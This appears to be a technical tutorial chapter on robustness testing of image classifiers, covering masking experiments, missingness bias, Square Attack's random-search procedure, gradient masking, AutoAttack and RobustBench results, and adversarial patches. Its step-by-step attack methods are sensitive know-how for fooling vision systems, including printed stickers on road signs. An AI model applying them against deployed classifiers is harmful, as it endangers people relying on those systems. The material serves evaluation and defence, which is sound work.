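Training on some corruptions may improve accuracy on another partly because they affect the network similarly. Schneider and colleagues found that the noise types in ImageNet-C shift a network's average activations in similar ways. Yin and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks on every available corruption except the one being tested. Accuracy on impulse noise rose from 54.3% to 90.2% with other kinds of noise in the training set, but accuracy on fog rose only from 90.0% to 90.6%.

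Successful fine-tuning shows that the failure can be repaired, but not what caused it inside the network. Training on blurred images could teach the network to use coarser detail, change its stored averages, or make it less dependent on texture. The tester still needs the other experiments to find out what changed.

### The likeliest cause for each corruption

The best-supported cause of errors on noisy images is that the network never learned to ignore random variation in fine detail. When Yin and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on images with Gaussian noise, its accuracy on such images rose from 44.9% to 69.6%, recovering almost four fifths of the accuracy lost to noise. Recomputing the averages recovers less than a third, so mismatched averages are probably a smaller part of the problem.

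The loss of fine detail, including edges, best explains errors on blurred images. Recomputing averages improved accuracy less for blur than for the other three families of corruption, while a filter that made the network use coarse detail improved it a lot. But that filter also blurs the training images, so the experiment can't fully separate the effect of depending on fine detail from the effect of not training on blurred images.

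The most likely cause of errors on low-contrast images is that responses inside the network become too small for its fixed thresholds and stored averages. The evidence for this is weaker, because the 42% in the table of recomputed averages also covers pixelation, JPEG compression and elastic distortion, and the edge-filter example illustrates the effect without measuring it. For a network with batch normalisation, a tester can check this by recomputing the averages on low-contrast images alone and counting how many errors disappear.

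## Testing with parts of the image masked

Noise, blur and low contrast usually affect the whole image, while a mask covers part of it and leaves the rest unchanged. A leaf stuck to a road sign or a hand in front of a face has the same effect.

A mask can cause errors by hiding the part of the image that the classifier needed, or by adding a new pattern, such as a black square with sharp edges, that the classifier may respond to instead of the object. Training can teach a classifier to ignore black squares but can't bring back a detail that the mask has completely hidden, so a tester needs to know which effect caused the errors.

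### Choosing a mask and its controls

The tester has to choose the mask's size, position, colour and opacity. If m is the mask's colour value and α its opacity, from 0 (invisible) to 1 (solid), each covered value x becomes

x′ = (1 − α)x + αm.

Suppose a black mask covers three grey pixels with values 100, 150 and 200. If the mask is solid, all three become 0 and the detail is lost. If it is half-transparent, they become 50, 75 and 100, and doubling them restores the original values. Apart from some rounding, a half-transparent mask of a known plain colour destroys no information, so a classifier's errors under such a mask come mainly from the pattern the mask adds.

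Two masks that each cover a tenth of the image can have very different effects if one hides a small bird and the other hides only sky. Testers should record how much of the object each mask covers, as well as how much of the image. Choosing mask positions at random measures the average effect, whereas searching for a position that causes a misclassification is an adversarial attack.

| Control | What stays the same | Result that points to the pattern |
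|---|---|---|
| Change the mask's colour | The hidden area | The error rate changes |
| Move the mask to the background | The mask's size and colour | Errors continue although the whole object is visible |
| Delete patches from a transformer's input instead of painting over them | The hidden area | The error rate falls |
| Train a copy of the model on masked images | The test images | Accuracy recovers |
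| Ask people to classify the masked images | The test images | People still name the object |

None of these controls is conclusive alone. The background can help a network identify an object, so covering it may also remove useful information. All plain colours might disturb a network equally, so an error rate that stays the same when the colour changes doesn't rule out the pattern as the cause.

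### Dropping patches

Naseer, Ranasinghe and colleagues (2021), in *Intriguing Properties of Vision Transformers*, divided ImageNet photographs into a 14 × 14 grid and set some of the 196 patches to zero. They chose the patches at random or used another network to select patches on the object or in the background. With half the patches zeroed at random, ResNet-50 classified 0.1% of the images correctly, no better than guessing. DeiT-S, a vision transformer of about the same size, classified 70% correctly. The larger DeiT-B still classified 37% correctly with 90% of the image missing.

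Transformers also divide images into patches, so this grid might have favoured them. Naseer and colleagues repeated the test with a shifted grid, with patches of other sizes and with single pixels. The transformers generally kept their lead, although it shrank considerably when very large patches hid most of the image.

Another of their experiments separates the two causes of error more clearly. They shrank each photograph to 128 pixels square and placed it in a corner of a black image 224 pixels square, which kept the whole object but at a lower resolution. DeiT-S classified 62.9% of these images correctly and ResNet-50 only 5.4%. Since DeiT-S classified most of them correctly, missing detail can't be the main reason for ResNet-50's failure.

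The DeiT models were trained with heavy data augmentation, which may explain part of their lead. *Random Erasing Data Augmentation* (2017) reported that blanking out random rectangles during training makes convolutional networks more robust to covered objects. *Architecture-Agnostic Masked Image Modeling* (2022) found that similar augmentation, or pre-training on masked images, helped both a vision transformer and ResNet-50.

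Newer convolutional networks also do better than those in the 2021 test. Lee, Bargal and colleagues (2023), in *Hardwiring ViT Patch Selectivity into CNNs using Patch Mixing*, cite a test in which ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, ignored dropped patches much better than ResNet-50 but still trailed transformers when much of the image was missing. In their own test, which replaced patches with pieces of other photographs, ConvNeXt lost much more accuracy than Swin, a transformer of similar size and similar accuracy on unaltered images. Training ConvNeXt on such mixed images eliminated this difference.

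The same training helped much less with realistic occlusion. It raised ConvNeXt-T's top-5 accuracy from 40.4% to 42.6% on photographs of objects behind blocks and cardboard, and its top-1 accuracy from 47.6% to 48.9% on ImageNet pictures with other objects pasted over them. Lee and colleagues call patch dropping a poor approximation of real occlusion, because objects that block the view have their own shapes and textures. *Robustness of Object Recognition under Extreme Occlusion in Humans and Computational Models* (2019) likewise concluded that handling a constant mask doesn't guarantee robustness to real-world occlusion.

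Later evidence supports the advantage of transformers more strongly than the size of the gap first reported. *Are Deep Learning Models Robust to Partial Object Occlusion* (2024) found them more accurate than convolutional networks on partly covered objects, and only modestly less accurate than people. Objects seen through fences or leaves were still much harder for models, especially convolutional ones.

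### Missingness bias

In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) studied which wrong answers classifiers give for masked images. When they blacked out small patches of a flatworm photograph, ResNet-50 labelled it "crossword puzzle", "jigsaw puzzle" or "cliff dwelling", depending on which patches were missing. They also blacked out half of each of 10,000 ImageNet photographs, and the model's answers shifted towards a few classes such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. They call this distortion missingness bias.

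They compared ResNet-50 with a small vision transformer, ViT-S. A transformer turns each patch into a token, a list of numbers, and can process any number of tokens, so they could delete the tokens for the hidden patches without replacing them. Most of ViT-S's predictions then stayed the same, and when one changed, the new class was usually related to the old one. ResNet-50's predictions were largely unrelated to the image by the time a quarter of it was black, and many changed even when the researchers blacked out the least important patches first.

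Jain and colleagues trained both networks with the same basic augmentation, so heavy augmentation can't explain the difference here. Deleting tokens explains only part of it, because ViT-S still had much less bias than ResNet-50 when they blacked out the patches instead, though more than when they deleted the tokens.

They also tried other ways of filling the same masked area. The dataset's average colour, a random colour for each image and a random colour for each pixel all gave results much like black. Filling the patches with a blurred copy of the photograph reduced the bias, but also revealed some of what was masked. Retraining ResNet-50 with half the patches blacked out removed much of the bias, while a ResNet-50 adversarially trained to resist ℓ2 attacks still showed a similar bias.

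The bias also affects transformers when the tester paints over patches. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, fine-tuned a vision transformer to find tumours in brain scans. Black patches pushed its answers towards "healthy", even when the tumour remained visible. This fits the earlier results, because Sridhar and colleagues painted the patches black instead of deleting the tokens.

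They measure the bias by comparing how often the model gives each answer on masked and clean images:

bias = Σ p(k) · ln[p(k) / q(k)],

where p(k) is the share of masked images that the model assigns to class k, and q(k) is the share of clean images. Suppose a model labels half the clean scans "healthy" and half "tumour", but labels 90% of the masked scans "healthy". The bias is 0.9 · ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 · ln(0.1/0.5) = 0.37. If the mask instead turned equal numbers of healthy scans into "tumour" and tumour scans into "healthy", the bias would be 0 despite the errors. The tester therefore needs the error rate as well.

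Sridhar and colleagues reduced the bias without retraining the network. They replaced its class scores z with corrected scores Wz + b, choosing W and b so that the answers on masked images matched the model's answers on the clean originals. This often worked as well as methods that needed much more computation, which suggests that the original scores still contained information about the right answer. They tested the correction on medical data with few classes. With 1,000 classes, it would have about a million adjustable numbers and could easily overfit a small set of images.

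### Geometric masks on 36 models

Website tests meant to block automated programs sometimes mask their images. In *Seeing Through the Mask*, Jabary, Kuzhagaliyev and colleagues (2024) imitated the overlays of one such service, hCaptcha, with repeated circles, diamonds, squares and a knitted pattern. At 50% opacity, circles lowered the accuracy of ViT-H, a large transformer, by 49 percentage points, and diamonds lowered it by 7. The researchers did not test people or check that the shapes covered equal areas. They chose the density and range of opacities by trying combinations on a CLIP model, so the settings depend partly on a classifier, although the masks are not fitted to individual images.

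Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, used these circles in a much larger test. They compared 36 models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images, using six families of change:

- random shifts in hue, saturation, contrast or brightness;
- circle masks at four opacities, from 20% to 55%;
- polygon masks with different numbers of sides, rows and nested outlines;
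- objects cut out and placed on black or noisy backgrounds;
- ImageNet-C, including its four spare corruptions;
- ImageNet-R, a collection of paintings, sketches and other renditions of ImageNet classes.

They call all six "black-box attacks", but none involves a search against the model being tested. The table gives their success rates.

| Change | Average of 36 models | ResNet-50 | SwinV2-L | DINOv2-G |
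|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour shifts | 8.0% | 7.4% | 3.2% | 1.9% |
| Circle masks | 49.0% | 80.4% | 9.5% | 13.4% |
| Polygon masks | 45.2% | 81.9% | 17.0% | 8.1% |
| New backgrounds | 23.0% | 19.7% | 24.9% | 10.7% |
| ImageNet-C | 26.2% | 39.3% | 16.4% | 9.6% |
| ImageNet-R | 27.1% | 56.5% | 29.7% | 17.9% |
| Mean of the six | 29.7% | 47.5% | 16.8% | 10.3% |

For ImageNet-C and ImageNet-R, Zimmerli and colleagues estimated the success rate from clean and altered accuracy alone. This doesn't account for images that the classifier gets right only after the change. On tests where they could calculate both figures, the estimate was 3.1 points too low on average.

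DINOv2-G, which was trained on 142 million selected images without labels, had the lowest mean of all 36 models, but SwinV2-L, a transformer trained on 14 million labelled images, did better on circles. Rankings also changed with opacity. One CLIP model had a lower success rate than another under the faintest circles (15.0% against 23.2%) but a higher one under the strongest (87.7% against 83.0%). Testing with one mask at one opacity is therefore a poor way to choose a model.

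### Training data and model size

Zimmerli and colleagues fitted two lines to the mean success rates:

success rate = 55.53 − 3.16 · log₁₀(training images)

success rate = 141.18 − 13.39 · log₁₀(parameters),

where parameters are the model's adjustable weights. Ten times as much data goes with a success rate about 3.2 percentage points lower, and a model ten times as large with one about 13.4 points lower.

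The lines only roughly summarize very different models. The data line predicts 29.8% for DINOv2-G, almost three times its actual 10.3%. The size line predicts about 14% for PaliGemma, the largest model tested, which averaged 32%. Zimmerli and colleagues attribute DINOv2's results partly to careful selection of its training images, but DINOv2 also differs from other models in its training method and design.

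Larger models also tend to have more training data, with a correlation of 0.59 between the two in this sample. Each line therefore includes some of the other factor's effect. To separate them, Zimmerli and colleagues fitted both together:

success rate = 137.67 − 0.46 · log₁₀(training images) − 12.53 · log₁₀(parameters).

The effect of model size barely changes, but the amount of data now has almost no effect. For a model of the same size, going from 1.2 million to 22 billion images would lower the success rate by only 2 points.

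Comparisons within model families support the estimate for size but not the one for data. The four DINOv2 models share the same training images, and the largest has 50 times as many parameters as the smallest. The mean success rate fell from 32.6% for the smallest to 10.3% for the largest, or about 13 points per tenfold increase in parameters. For data, the closest comparison is between two MetaCLIP models, which are CLIP models of the same design. Moving from 400 million to 2.5 billion training images lowered the mean from 27.1% to 24.3%, or about 3.5 points per tenfold increase in images. More images from a similar source may therefore help more than the estimate of 0.46 points suggests. Differences in data quality could hide this effect when all 36 models are pooled.

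None of these equations predicts performance under an optimised attack. Zimmerli and colleagues leave gradient-based attacks to future work.

### People and masked images

Six people classified images covered by a dense grid of hexagons, the polygon mask that was usually hardest for the models. The images came from ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes, and the participants had no time limit. Both the participants and the models had to choose among only those ten classes.

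| Observer | No mask | 25% opacity | 38% opacity | 50% opacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (average) | 100% | 97.3% | 96.0% | 93.3% |
| DINOv2-B | 100.0% | 99.3% | 95.8% | 86.5% |
| CLIP ViT-B-16 | 99.3% | 96.3% | 87.4% | 69.1% |
| ResNet-50 | 99.9% | 89.3% | 52.1% | 26.2% |
| ResNet-50 fine-tuned on masks | 99.9% | 99.1% | 97.4% | 87.2% |

People scored above 93% at every opacity, so the masks left most objects recognisable. DINOv2-B did better than people at 25% opacity, and the fine-tuned ResNet-50 did better than people at both 25% and 38%. These results don't support Zimmerli and colleagues' conclusion that people were more robust than the models at all levels.

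At 50% opacity, people were six or seven percentage points more accurate than the best models. Six people each classified 25 images at this level and got 140 of the 150 answers right. The standard error of their accuracy is about 2 points if the answers are independent, and larger if everyone found the same few images difficult. The lead is probably real, but its size is uncertain. DINOv2-G, the most robust model in the main test, was not part of this comparison.

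### What fine-tuning on masks teaches

The fine-tuned ResNet-50 is also a control for information lost to masking. Under the strongest mask, it classified 87.2% of images correctly, compared with 26.2% for the ordinary network, so most of the images the ordinary network got wrong still contained enough information to classify them.

Zimmerli and colleagues fine-tuned three ResNet-50 networks with half the training images masked at 25% opacity. The first was trained on a single triangle pattern in one colour scheme, the second on the same pattern in two colour schemes, and the third on random patterns in both schemes. The training also helped against stronger opacity, rotated masks and new shapes. Masks made of 5-sided and 20-sided polygons had a success rate below 16% in fooling all three networks, compared with 38.7% and 46.8%, respectively, for an ordinary ResNet-50.

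The benefit of fine-tuning did not carry over well to new colours. The network trained on one colour scheme made more errors on the other two, and all three networks did worse on a scheme that none had seen. The network trained on random patterns and two schemes did best when both the shape and the colours were new. Fine-tuning also lowered accuracy on clean images from 80.0% to between 75% and 77%.

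A network can therefore learn from masked examples without learning to ignore covers in general. These networks may have learned to discount particular colours, which would work for any polygon in those colours. The earlier networks that learned to handle impulse noise but failed on uniform noise had a similar limitation. Developers who train on masks should vary the colours as well as the shapes, and reserve some colours for the final test. As with LAION-C's stickers and shapes, a score on masks like those used in training doesn't measure how the classifier handles an unfamiliar cover.

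## Testing with Square Attack

Square Attack makes random changes to an image. Unlike a corruption or a fixed mask, it checks the classifier's scores after each change and keeps only the changes that bring the image closer to being misclassified. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues designed it in *Square Attack* (2019) for black-box attackers who can read the class scores. Testers with full access to the model also use it, because gradient-based attacks can fail on a weak model and make it look strong.

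### Gradient masking

Some defences make the slope that PGD follows zero or misleading without removing the errors, an effect known as gradient masking. Suppose a defence rounds every pixel value to the nearest multiple of 20 before classifying the image. The values 103, 104 and 105 all become 100, so the slope at 104 is zero and gives PGD no direction in which to change the pixel. But raising the value from 104 to 112 makes it round to 120, which may be enough to cause an error. An attack that tries the larger change and compares the scores can find that error.

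Andriushchenko and colleagues tested Square Attack on the handwritten-digit classifier of Mądry and colleagues, which was trained to resist ℓ∞ attacks. With an ℓ2 budget of 2.5, PGD run from 100 random starting points left the classifier with 36.0% accuracy, while one run of Square Attack left it with 2.4%. On another defended digit classifier, one PGD run left 70.6% accuracy and one Square Attack run left 2.6%. PGD needed 10,000 starting points to bring this second classifier's accuracy down to 5.0%.

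A white-box attacker knows everything that a black-box attacker knows, so a good white-box attack should find at least as many errors. If Square Attack, which is black-box, causes more errors than the white-box attacks, the defence is probably masking its gradients. *Interpretability-Guided Test-Time Adversarial Defense* (2024) applies this reasoning to earlier defences and concludes that two of them, CAAA and SODEF, mask their gradients.

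Raising the budget to 255/255 gives another check, because the attacker can then replace the whole image and accuracy should fall to 0%. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), which tests classifiers for voting papers, reports a small network that kept 16% accuracy under a gradient attack called MIM with this budget. No network can be robust at that budget, so the attack must have failed.

### How the search works

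Square Attack uses random search, an optimisation method from the 1960s that tries random changes and keeps those that help. It measures progress with the margin loss:

margin = score of the true class − highest score of any other class.

The margin is positive while the classifier is right and negative once it is wrong. The ℓ∞ version works as follows:

1. Cover the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide. Within each stripe, raise or lower each of the three colours by the full budget ε, choosing the direction at random.
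2. Choose a random position for a square, with a side length set by a schedule.
3. For each colour, choose a random direction and set every value in the square to its original value plus or minus ε. Clip any value that leaves the allowed range.
4. Submit the image. If the margin is lower than the best so far, keep the square, and otherwise undo it.
5. Return to step 2, and stop when the margin is negative or the queries run out.

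Throughout the attack, every value differs from the original by exactly ε, except where clipping reduces the change. Andriushchenko and colleagues chose this because successful ℓ∞ attacks usually change values by the maximum allowed.

Square Attack starts with large squares and shrinks them on a schedule. The side of each square is √(p × w²), rounded to the nearest whole number, where p is the share of pixels to change and w is the width of the image in pixels. For a 224-pixel image and p = 5%, this is √(0.05 × 50,176) = 50.1, so the side is 50 pixels. Halving p to 2.5% gives a side of 35, and halving it again gives 25. With a limit of 10,000 queries, p halves at iterations 10, 50, 200, 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 6,000 and 8,000. After the last halving, the side is 3 pixels.

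Suppose the budget is 4/255 and the classifier gives the striped copy of a panda picture a score of 0.62 for "panda" and 0.21 for "gibbon", the next-highest score. The margin between them is 0.41. The first square covers 2,500 pixels and happens to raise red and lower green and blue. A red value that was 120 in the original and 116 in its stripe is now 124. The new scores are 0.55 and 0.29, so the margin has fallen to 0.26 and the program keeps the square. The second square, elsewhere in the image, produces scores of 0.57 and 0.24. The margin of 0.33 is larger than 0.26, so the program removes the second square and tries a third.

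The ℓ2 version limits the total size of the change across the image, so a larger change in one place leaves less for the rest. It starts with a 5 × 5 grid of tiles. At each step it picks two random windows, erases the change in one and uses the allowance this frees to change the other. The new pattern has two peaks of opposite sign that fade towards the edges, imitating the concentrated changes that ℓ2 attacks tend to find. It then keeps or rejects the step by the same rule.

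### Why squares and stripes work

A convolutional filter computes a weighted sum of the pixels it covers, so changing one pixel affects only one term, while changing a block of pixels can affect all of them. If an attacker changes a 6 × 6 square of pixels, a 3 × 3 filter fits entirely inside the changed area at 16 positions. It fits at ten positions if the same 36 pixels form a 3 × 12 strip, and usually at none if they are scattered. Andriushchenko and colleagues prove that, for a given number of pixels, a square or the shape nearest to it contains the most such positions.

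Moving every pixel in the square in the same direction within each colour channel also helps, because neighbouring pixels often have similar slopes. If all 2,500 pixels in a 50×50 square have the same slope, moving them together has 2,500 times the effect of moving one. Moving each in a random direction typically has only about 50 times the effect (√2,500), because most of the changes cancel out.

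Both arguments are simplified. The filter count gives only the largest effect a change could have. For example, an even change of colour affects an edge filter only at the square's border, not inside it. An experiment by Andriushchenko and colleagues gives better evidence. They varied the design and attacked the same ResNet-50, with a budget of 0.05 on the 0-to-1 scale.

| Shape of each change | Directions within a colour | Starting pattern | Mean queries | Median queries |
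|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered pixels | Independent | Random noise | 393 | 132 |
| Scattered pixels | Independent | Vertical stripes | 401 | 48 |
| Scattered pixels | The same | Vertical stripes | 339 | 53 |
| Square | Independent | Vertical stripes | 153 | 15 |
| Square | The same | Random noise | 91 | 26 |
| Square | The same | Vertical stripes | 73 | 11 |

All six versions of the attack fooled the network on every image it had classified correctly. Even scattered pixel noise is enough if the program keeps only selected pieces, and the squares mainly make the search faster. The stripes lower the median number of queries much more than the mean, so they help most with images that are already easy to attack.

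One-pixel stripes are the kind of fine pattern that caused many errors in ordinary networks in the frequency experiments. Each border between stripes of opposite sign also adds a false edge the full height of the picture, which can affect a filter's output at every position along that edge.

### Results on ImageNet models

The original tests used 1,000 ImageNet images, a limit of 10,000 queries per image and three undefended networks that were already old in 2019. The table gives the success rate and, in brackets, the mean number of queries for successful attacks.

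| Network | ℓ∞ 0.05 (12.75/255) | ℓ∞ 4/255 | ℓ2 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | 99.7% (197) | 94.6% (1,013) | 92.9% (1,100) |
| ResNet-50 | 100% (73) | 99.7% (652) | 99.3% (616) |
| VGG-16 | 100% (31) | 99.5% (424) | 99.2% (377) |

Black-box attacks at the time usually used the larger ℓ∞ budget, which produces visible changes to the image. Square Attack still nearly always succeeded at 4/255, where the changes are not visible. At the larger budget, its closest competitor, SignHunter, needed 1.8 to 3 times as many queries on average.

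Wang (2022), in *Evaluation of Four Black-box Adversarial Attacks and Some Query-efficient Improvement Analysis*, repeated the test at 0.05 and got nearly the same mean query counts: 217, 78 and 31. Placing 16 squares at a time instead of one roughly doubled the number of queries, and other schedules for shrinking the squares made little difference.

Forcing one particular wrong answer takes many more queries than causing any wrong answer. On Inception v3, with the same ℓ∞ budget of 0.05 and a limit of 100,000 queries, the attack always made the model predict a randomly chosen target class, but it needed 4,584 queries on average, about 23 times as many.

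Random noise does far less harm than these attacks, even when its ℓ2 norm is larger, so accuracy under noise does not reveal how vulnerable a classifier is to them. The ordinary ResNet-50 in the frequency experiments still classified 44.9% of images correctly under ImageNet-C's Gaussian noise, averaged over the five severities. Even the weakest severity has a standard deviation of 0.08 and an ℓ2 norm of about 31. Square Attack left a similar ResNet-50 with no correct answers using an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05, which allows an ℓ2 norm of at most 19.4.

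The stripes are an exception. On VGG-16, the median number of queries at 0.05 was one, so the stripes alone caused an error for at least half the images. The program adds them before using any of the classifier's scores, so by the definition used here they are a corruption, and a very harmful one for their size. A tester can apply them to every image and score the result like any other corruption.

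### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Square Attack is one of the four attacks in AutoAttack. The others are FAB, which looks for the smallest change that causes an error, and two versions of APGD, a form of PGD that adjusts its step size automatically. An image counts towards robust accuracy only if the classifier gets it right under all four attacks.

On most models trained to resist attacks, APGD finds nearly all the errors and Square Attack adds few or none. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) reports that FAB and Square Attack found no errors that APGD had missed on its models, and says this is consistent with no gradient masking. But on all nine digit classifiers in an early evaluation, Square Attack caused more errors than AutoAttack's white-box attacks.

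RobustBench uses AutoAttack to rank models, and ranks them separately on CIFAR-10-C. It restricts the kinds of model it accepts, since no fixed set of attacks works on every defence. It also invites researchers to submit adaptive attacks, each designed for a particular defence, and aims to show the lowest accuracy anyone has found. The table lists the leading models in the copy of the leaderboard that Bunzel analysed in July 2026, whose newest entries dated from 2024.

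| Images and budget | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.28% | 20% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 95.5% | 87.28% | 9% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 78.8% | 62.12% | 21% |

Another model has probably exceeded the ImageNet figure. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes a large vision transformer, trained on attacked images from a web-scale collection, that beat the previous ℓ∞ record on ImageNet by 11.4 percentage points. If that record was the 59.56% of the Swin-L transformer that once led RobustBench's list, the new model reached about 71%.

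All three models in the table use MeanSparse, a method that masks gradients. *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024) adds a step before each activation function in a network already trained to resist attacks. If an internal value is close to its average, the step replaces it with that average. Small changes within that range then have no effect, so the gradient there is zero. Adding this step to the best CIFAR-10 model of Bartoldson and colleagues raised its robust accuracy from 73.71% to 75.28%.

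Amini and colleagues acknowledge the gradient masking and use Square Attack to check whether it explains the gain. On a small CIFAR-10 network, MeanSparse raised accuracy under APGD from 49.1% to 50.4%, and under Square Attack from 57.4% to 60.3%. They also designed an attack to avoid the values MeanSparse would block, and MeanSparse still raised accuracy by two points. That attack also uses gradients, so Square Attack is the more independent check. The improvement is probably real, but this experiment can't confirm its exact size on the much larger record-holding models.

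Small differences between published scores can also come from the choice of images. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) reports 62.3% for a robust Swin-L on a random sample of 1,000 ImageNet images. The same model appears to have scored 59.56% on RobustBench. The difference is as large as MeanSparse's gain on ImageNet, so testers should compare models on the same images.

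### Too few queries

At 4/255, half of the successful attacks on the undefended ResNet-50 took 213 queries or more. A tester who stopped each attack after 200 queries would have fooled the model on fewer than half of the images and might have called it fairly robust. With up to 10,000 queries, the attack fooled it on 99.7%. Defended models can need more queries. Andriushchenko and colleagues used 20,000 queries and 50 random restarts on the hardest digit classifiers. Plotting the success rate against the number of queries shows whether the rate was still rising when the attack stopped.

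The schedule for shrinking the squares should change with the query limit. With only 1,000 queries, the squares should shrink ten times as fast, and the first halvings should come at iterations 1, 5 and 20. If the tester keeps the original schedule, the attack will end before it tries any small squares.

A low mean number of queries can also be misleading, because the mean leaves out failed attacks. With an ℓ2 budget of 5 on Inception v3, Square Attack averaged 1,100 queries and a rival attack, SimBA, averaged 651. But SimBA failed on 35.5% of the images and Square Attack on 7.1%, so Square Attack's mean included many harder images. On the images where these two attacks and a third all succeeded, Square Attack averaged 352 queries and SimBA 647.

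### What the model receives and returns

Many classifiers standardise their input by subtracting an average from each colour and dividing by a standard deviation, which is about 0.225 for ImageNet. If the tester applies a budget of 4/255 after this step, the real limit on the original scale is 0.225 × 4/255, or about 0.9/255, less than a quarter of the intended budget. Measuring the largest difference between the original and attacked images before any preprocessing reveals this mistake. Saving the attacked image as an 8-bit file and classifying it again is also useful, because rounding can undo an attack or push it over the budget. On a scale from 0 to 1, for example, a limit of 0.05 is 12.75 pixel levels, which the file has to round to 12 or 13.

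Preprocessing can also change which images the tester attacks. The published code for Bandits, another black-box attack, left out standardisation when selecting images that the network classified correctly. After Andriushchenko and colleagues fixed this, the attack's failure rate on VGG-16 was 2.0%, compared with 8.4% in the original paper.

Commercial services often return less than the full list of scores. Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023) reviewed 164 black-box attacks in *SoK* and found that new attacks often had more information than the older ones they were said to beat. Square Attack needs only the top two scores when any wrong answer will do, because they are enough to calculate the margin while the classifier is right. If the service returns only a label, the tester needs a decision-based attack instead. Rounded scores can also stall Square Attack. If a square lowers the margin from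 0.413 to 0.411 but the service rounds to two decimal places, the program detects no improvement and discards the square.

### Randomised defences

Some defences add random noise to each image before classifying it, so the same image can get different scores each time. This can make a model look more or less robust to Square Attack than it is. For example, suppose the true margin is 0.30, but one query happens to return 0.15. The program records 0.15 as the best so far and then rejects squares that would have lowered the true margin to 0.20, so the model looks more robust than it is.

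The model can also look less robust than it is. The program stops at the first wrong answer, so a defence that misclassifies a certain image once in 1,000 queries will probably do so within 10,000 queries, even if the squares have no effect. To avoid both problems, the tester can average the outputs of several queries for each candidate, which takes more computation, and then classify the final image many times to see how often the error recurs.

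White-box attacks need similar averaging. *One Stone, Two Birds* (2025) reports that the most damaging attack on its own defence was PGD with gradients averaged over random draws, and uses accuracy under this attack as the defence's robust accuracy.

Randomness alone gives little protection. One defence averaged a network's outputs over randomly chosen points around each image. With perturbations of up to 8/255, its accuracy under PGD was 88.4% on CIFAR-10 and 76.1% on ImageNet, but under Square Attack it was 15.8% and 0.4%.

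### When the attack fails

If Square Attack fails on an image, another change within the budget may still make the classifier get it wrong. On the small CIFAR-10 network that Amini and colleagues tested before adding MeanSparse, accuracy was 57.4% under Square Attack but 49.1% under APGD. For about 8% of the images, APGD therefore caused an error where Square Attack did not.

Theory doesn't guarantee that random search finds the worst change either. Andriushchenko and colleagues prove that, for a smooth loss and no limit on the size of the change, a similar search eventually reaches a point where the slope of the loss is close to zero. That point may not be the worst one, and the proof doesn't cover the version that worked best in practice, which uses one direction per colour.

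A tester with access to the model should therefore run gradient attacks as well and combine the results image by image. For example, a classifier might label 90 of 100 images correctly before any attack. If APGD fools it on 40 of those, and Square Attack fools it on 30, including five that APGD missed, the two attacks together fool it on 45. That leaves 45 images classified correctly, so its robust accuracy is at most 45%.

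## Testing with adversarial patches

An adversarial patch changes only the pixels in one small area but can give them any values, whereas Square Attack changes every pixel a little. The patch doesn't need to be hidden from people, so an attacker can print it as a sticker and put it on a table or a road sign.

An ℓ∞ budget limits how much each colour value can change, while a patch budget limits which pixels can change. On a 224-pixel-square image, Square Attack with an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 can change all 150,528 colour values, but the ℓ2 norm of the change is at most 6.1. A patch 32 pixels square covers only 2% of the image, but turning its pixels from black to white gives an ℓ2 norm of about 55. The ℓ∞ budget excludes almost any visible patch, so a classifier that does well under one budget may still do badly under the other.

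### Training a patch to work anywhere

Most attacks fit a change to a single image. Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, trained a patch that would make a classifier give a chosen answer, such as "toaster", for almost any scene. They looked for the patch p that maximises

average of log P(target class | A(p, x, l, t)),

where A(p, x, l, t) is the photograph x with the patch pasted at position l after a transformation t, which rotates and resizes it. The average is over random choices of x, l and t, and each has a purpose:

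- Averaging over photographs keeps the patch from depending on the details of one scene.
- Averaging over positions lets it work wherever it appears in the picture.
- Averaging over scales allows for a camera that is nearer or farther away.
- Averaging over rotations allows for a tilted camera or a crooked sticker.

Because of the logarithm, raising the target's probability from 0.01 to 0.02 counts as much as raising it from 0.5 to 1. Training therefore puts most weight on placements where the patch fails badly.

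Brown and colleagues photographed a banana on a table, and VGG16 labelled the image "banana" with 97% confidence. When they placed a printed patch next to the banana, the label changed to "toaster" with 99% confidence. They also ran a black-box attack, training a patch on four networks and testing it on a fifth. As a control, they pasted in a photograph of a real toaster, which was much less effective than the trained patches. The patches therefore don't work merely by showing the classifier a toaster.

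### Small patches beside the object

In *LaVAN*, Karmon, Zoran and Goldberg (2018) note that the patches of Brown and colleagues had to cover about 10% of the image to succeed about 90% of the time. Their own patch was 42 pixels square on an image 299 pixels square, or 2% of the pixels, and they put it near the corners, where it was least likely to cover the main object. The table shows how often it fooled Inception v3.

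| Patch | Chosen wrong answer | Any wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted to one image and position, unlimited values | 91% | 98% |
| Fitted to many images and positions, unlimited values | 89% | 100% |
| Fitted to many images and positions, valid pixel values | 74.1% | 78.9% |

"Unlimited values" means the patch could contain numbers below 0 or above 1, which neither an image file nor a printed sticker can represent. Only the last row describes an attack that someone could carry out with a real image. Karmon and colleagues tested the patches in the last two rows on 100 new photographs, always placing them in the bottom right corner.

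A patch's success also depended on its target class. A patch for "baseball" fooled the network on over 90% of images from most classes, while one for "volcano" usually worked on fewer than 20%. Testing only one target could therefore give a misleading result.

These attacks need access to the model's gradients. *Sparse-RS* (2020) uses random search, like Square Attack, to make patches using only the model's outputs. It can also make a patch that forces a chosen answer on many different images, without training the patch on a substitute model.

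### Separating the pattern from the cover

A patch hides whatever is behind it, so some of the errors it causes might also occur with a plain mask. To find out how many, a tester can make three copies of each image and cover the same square area with a plain colour in the first, random noise in the second, and the optimised patch in the third.

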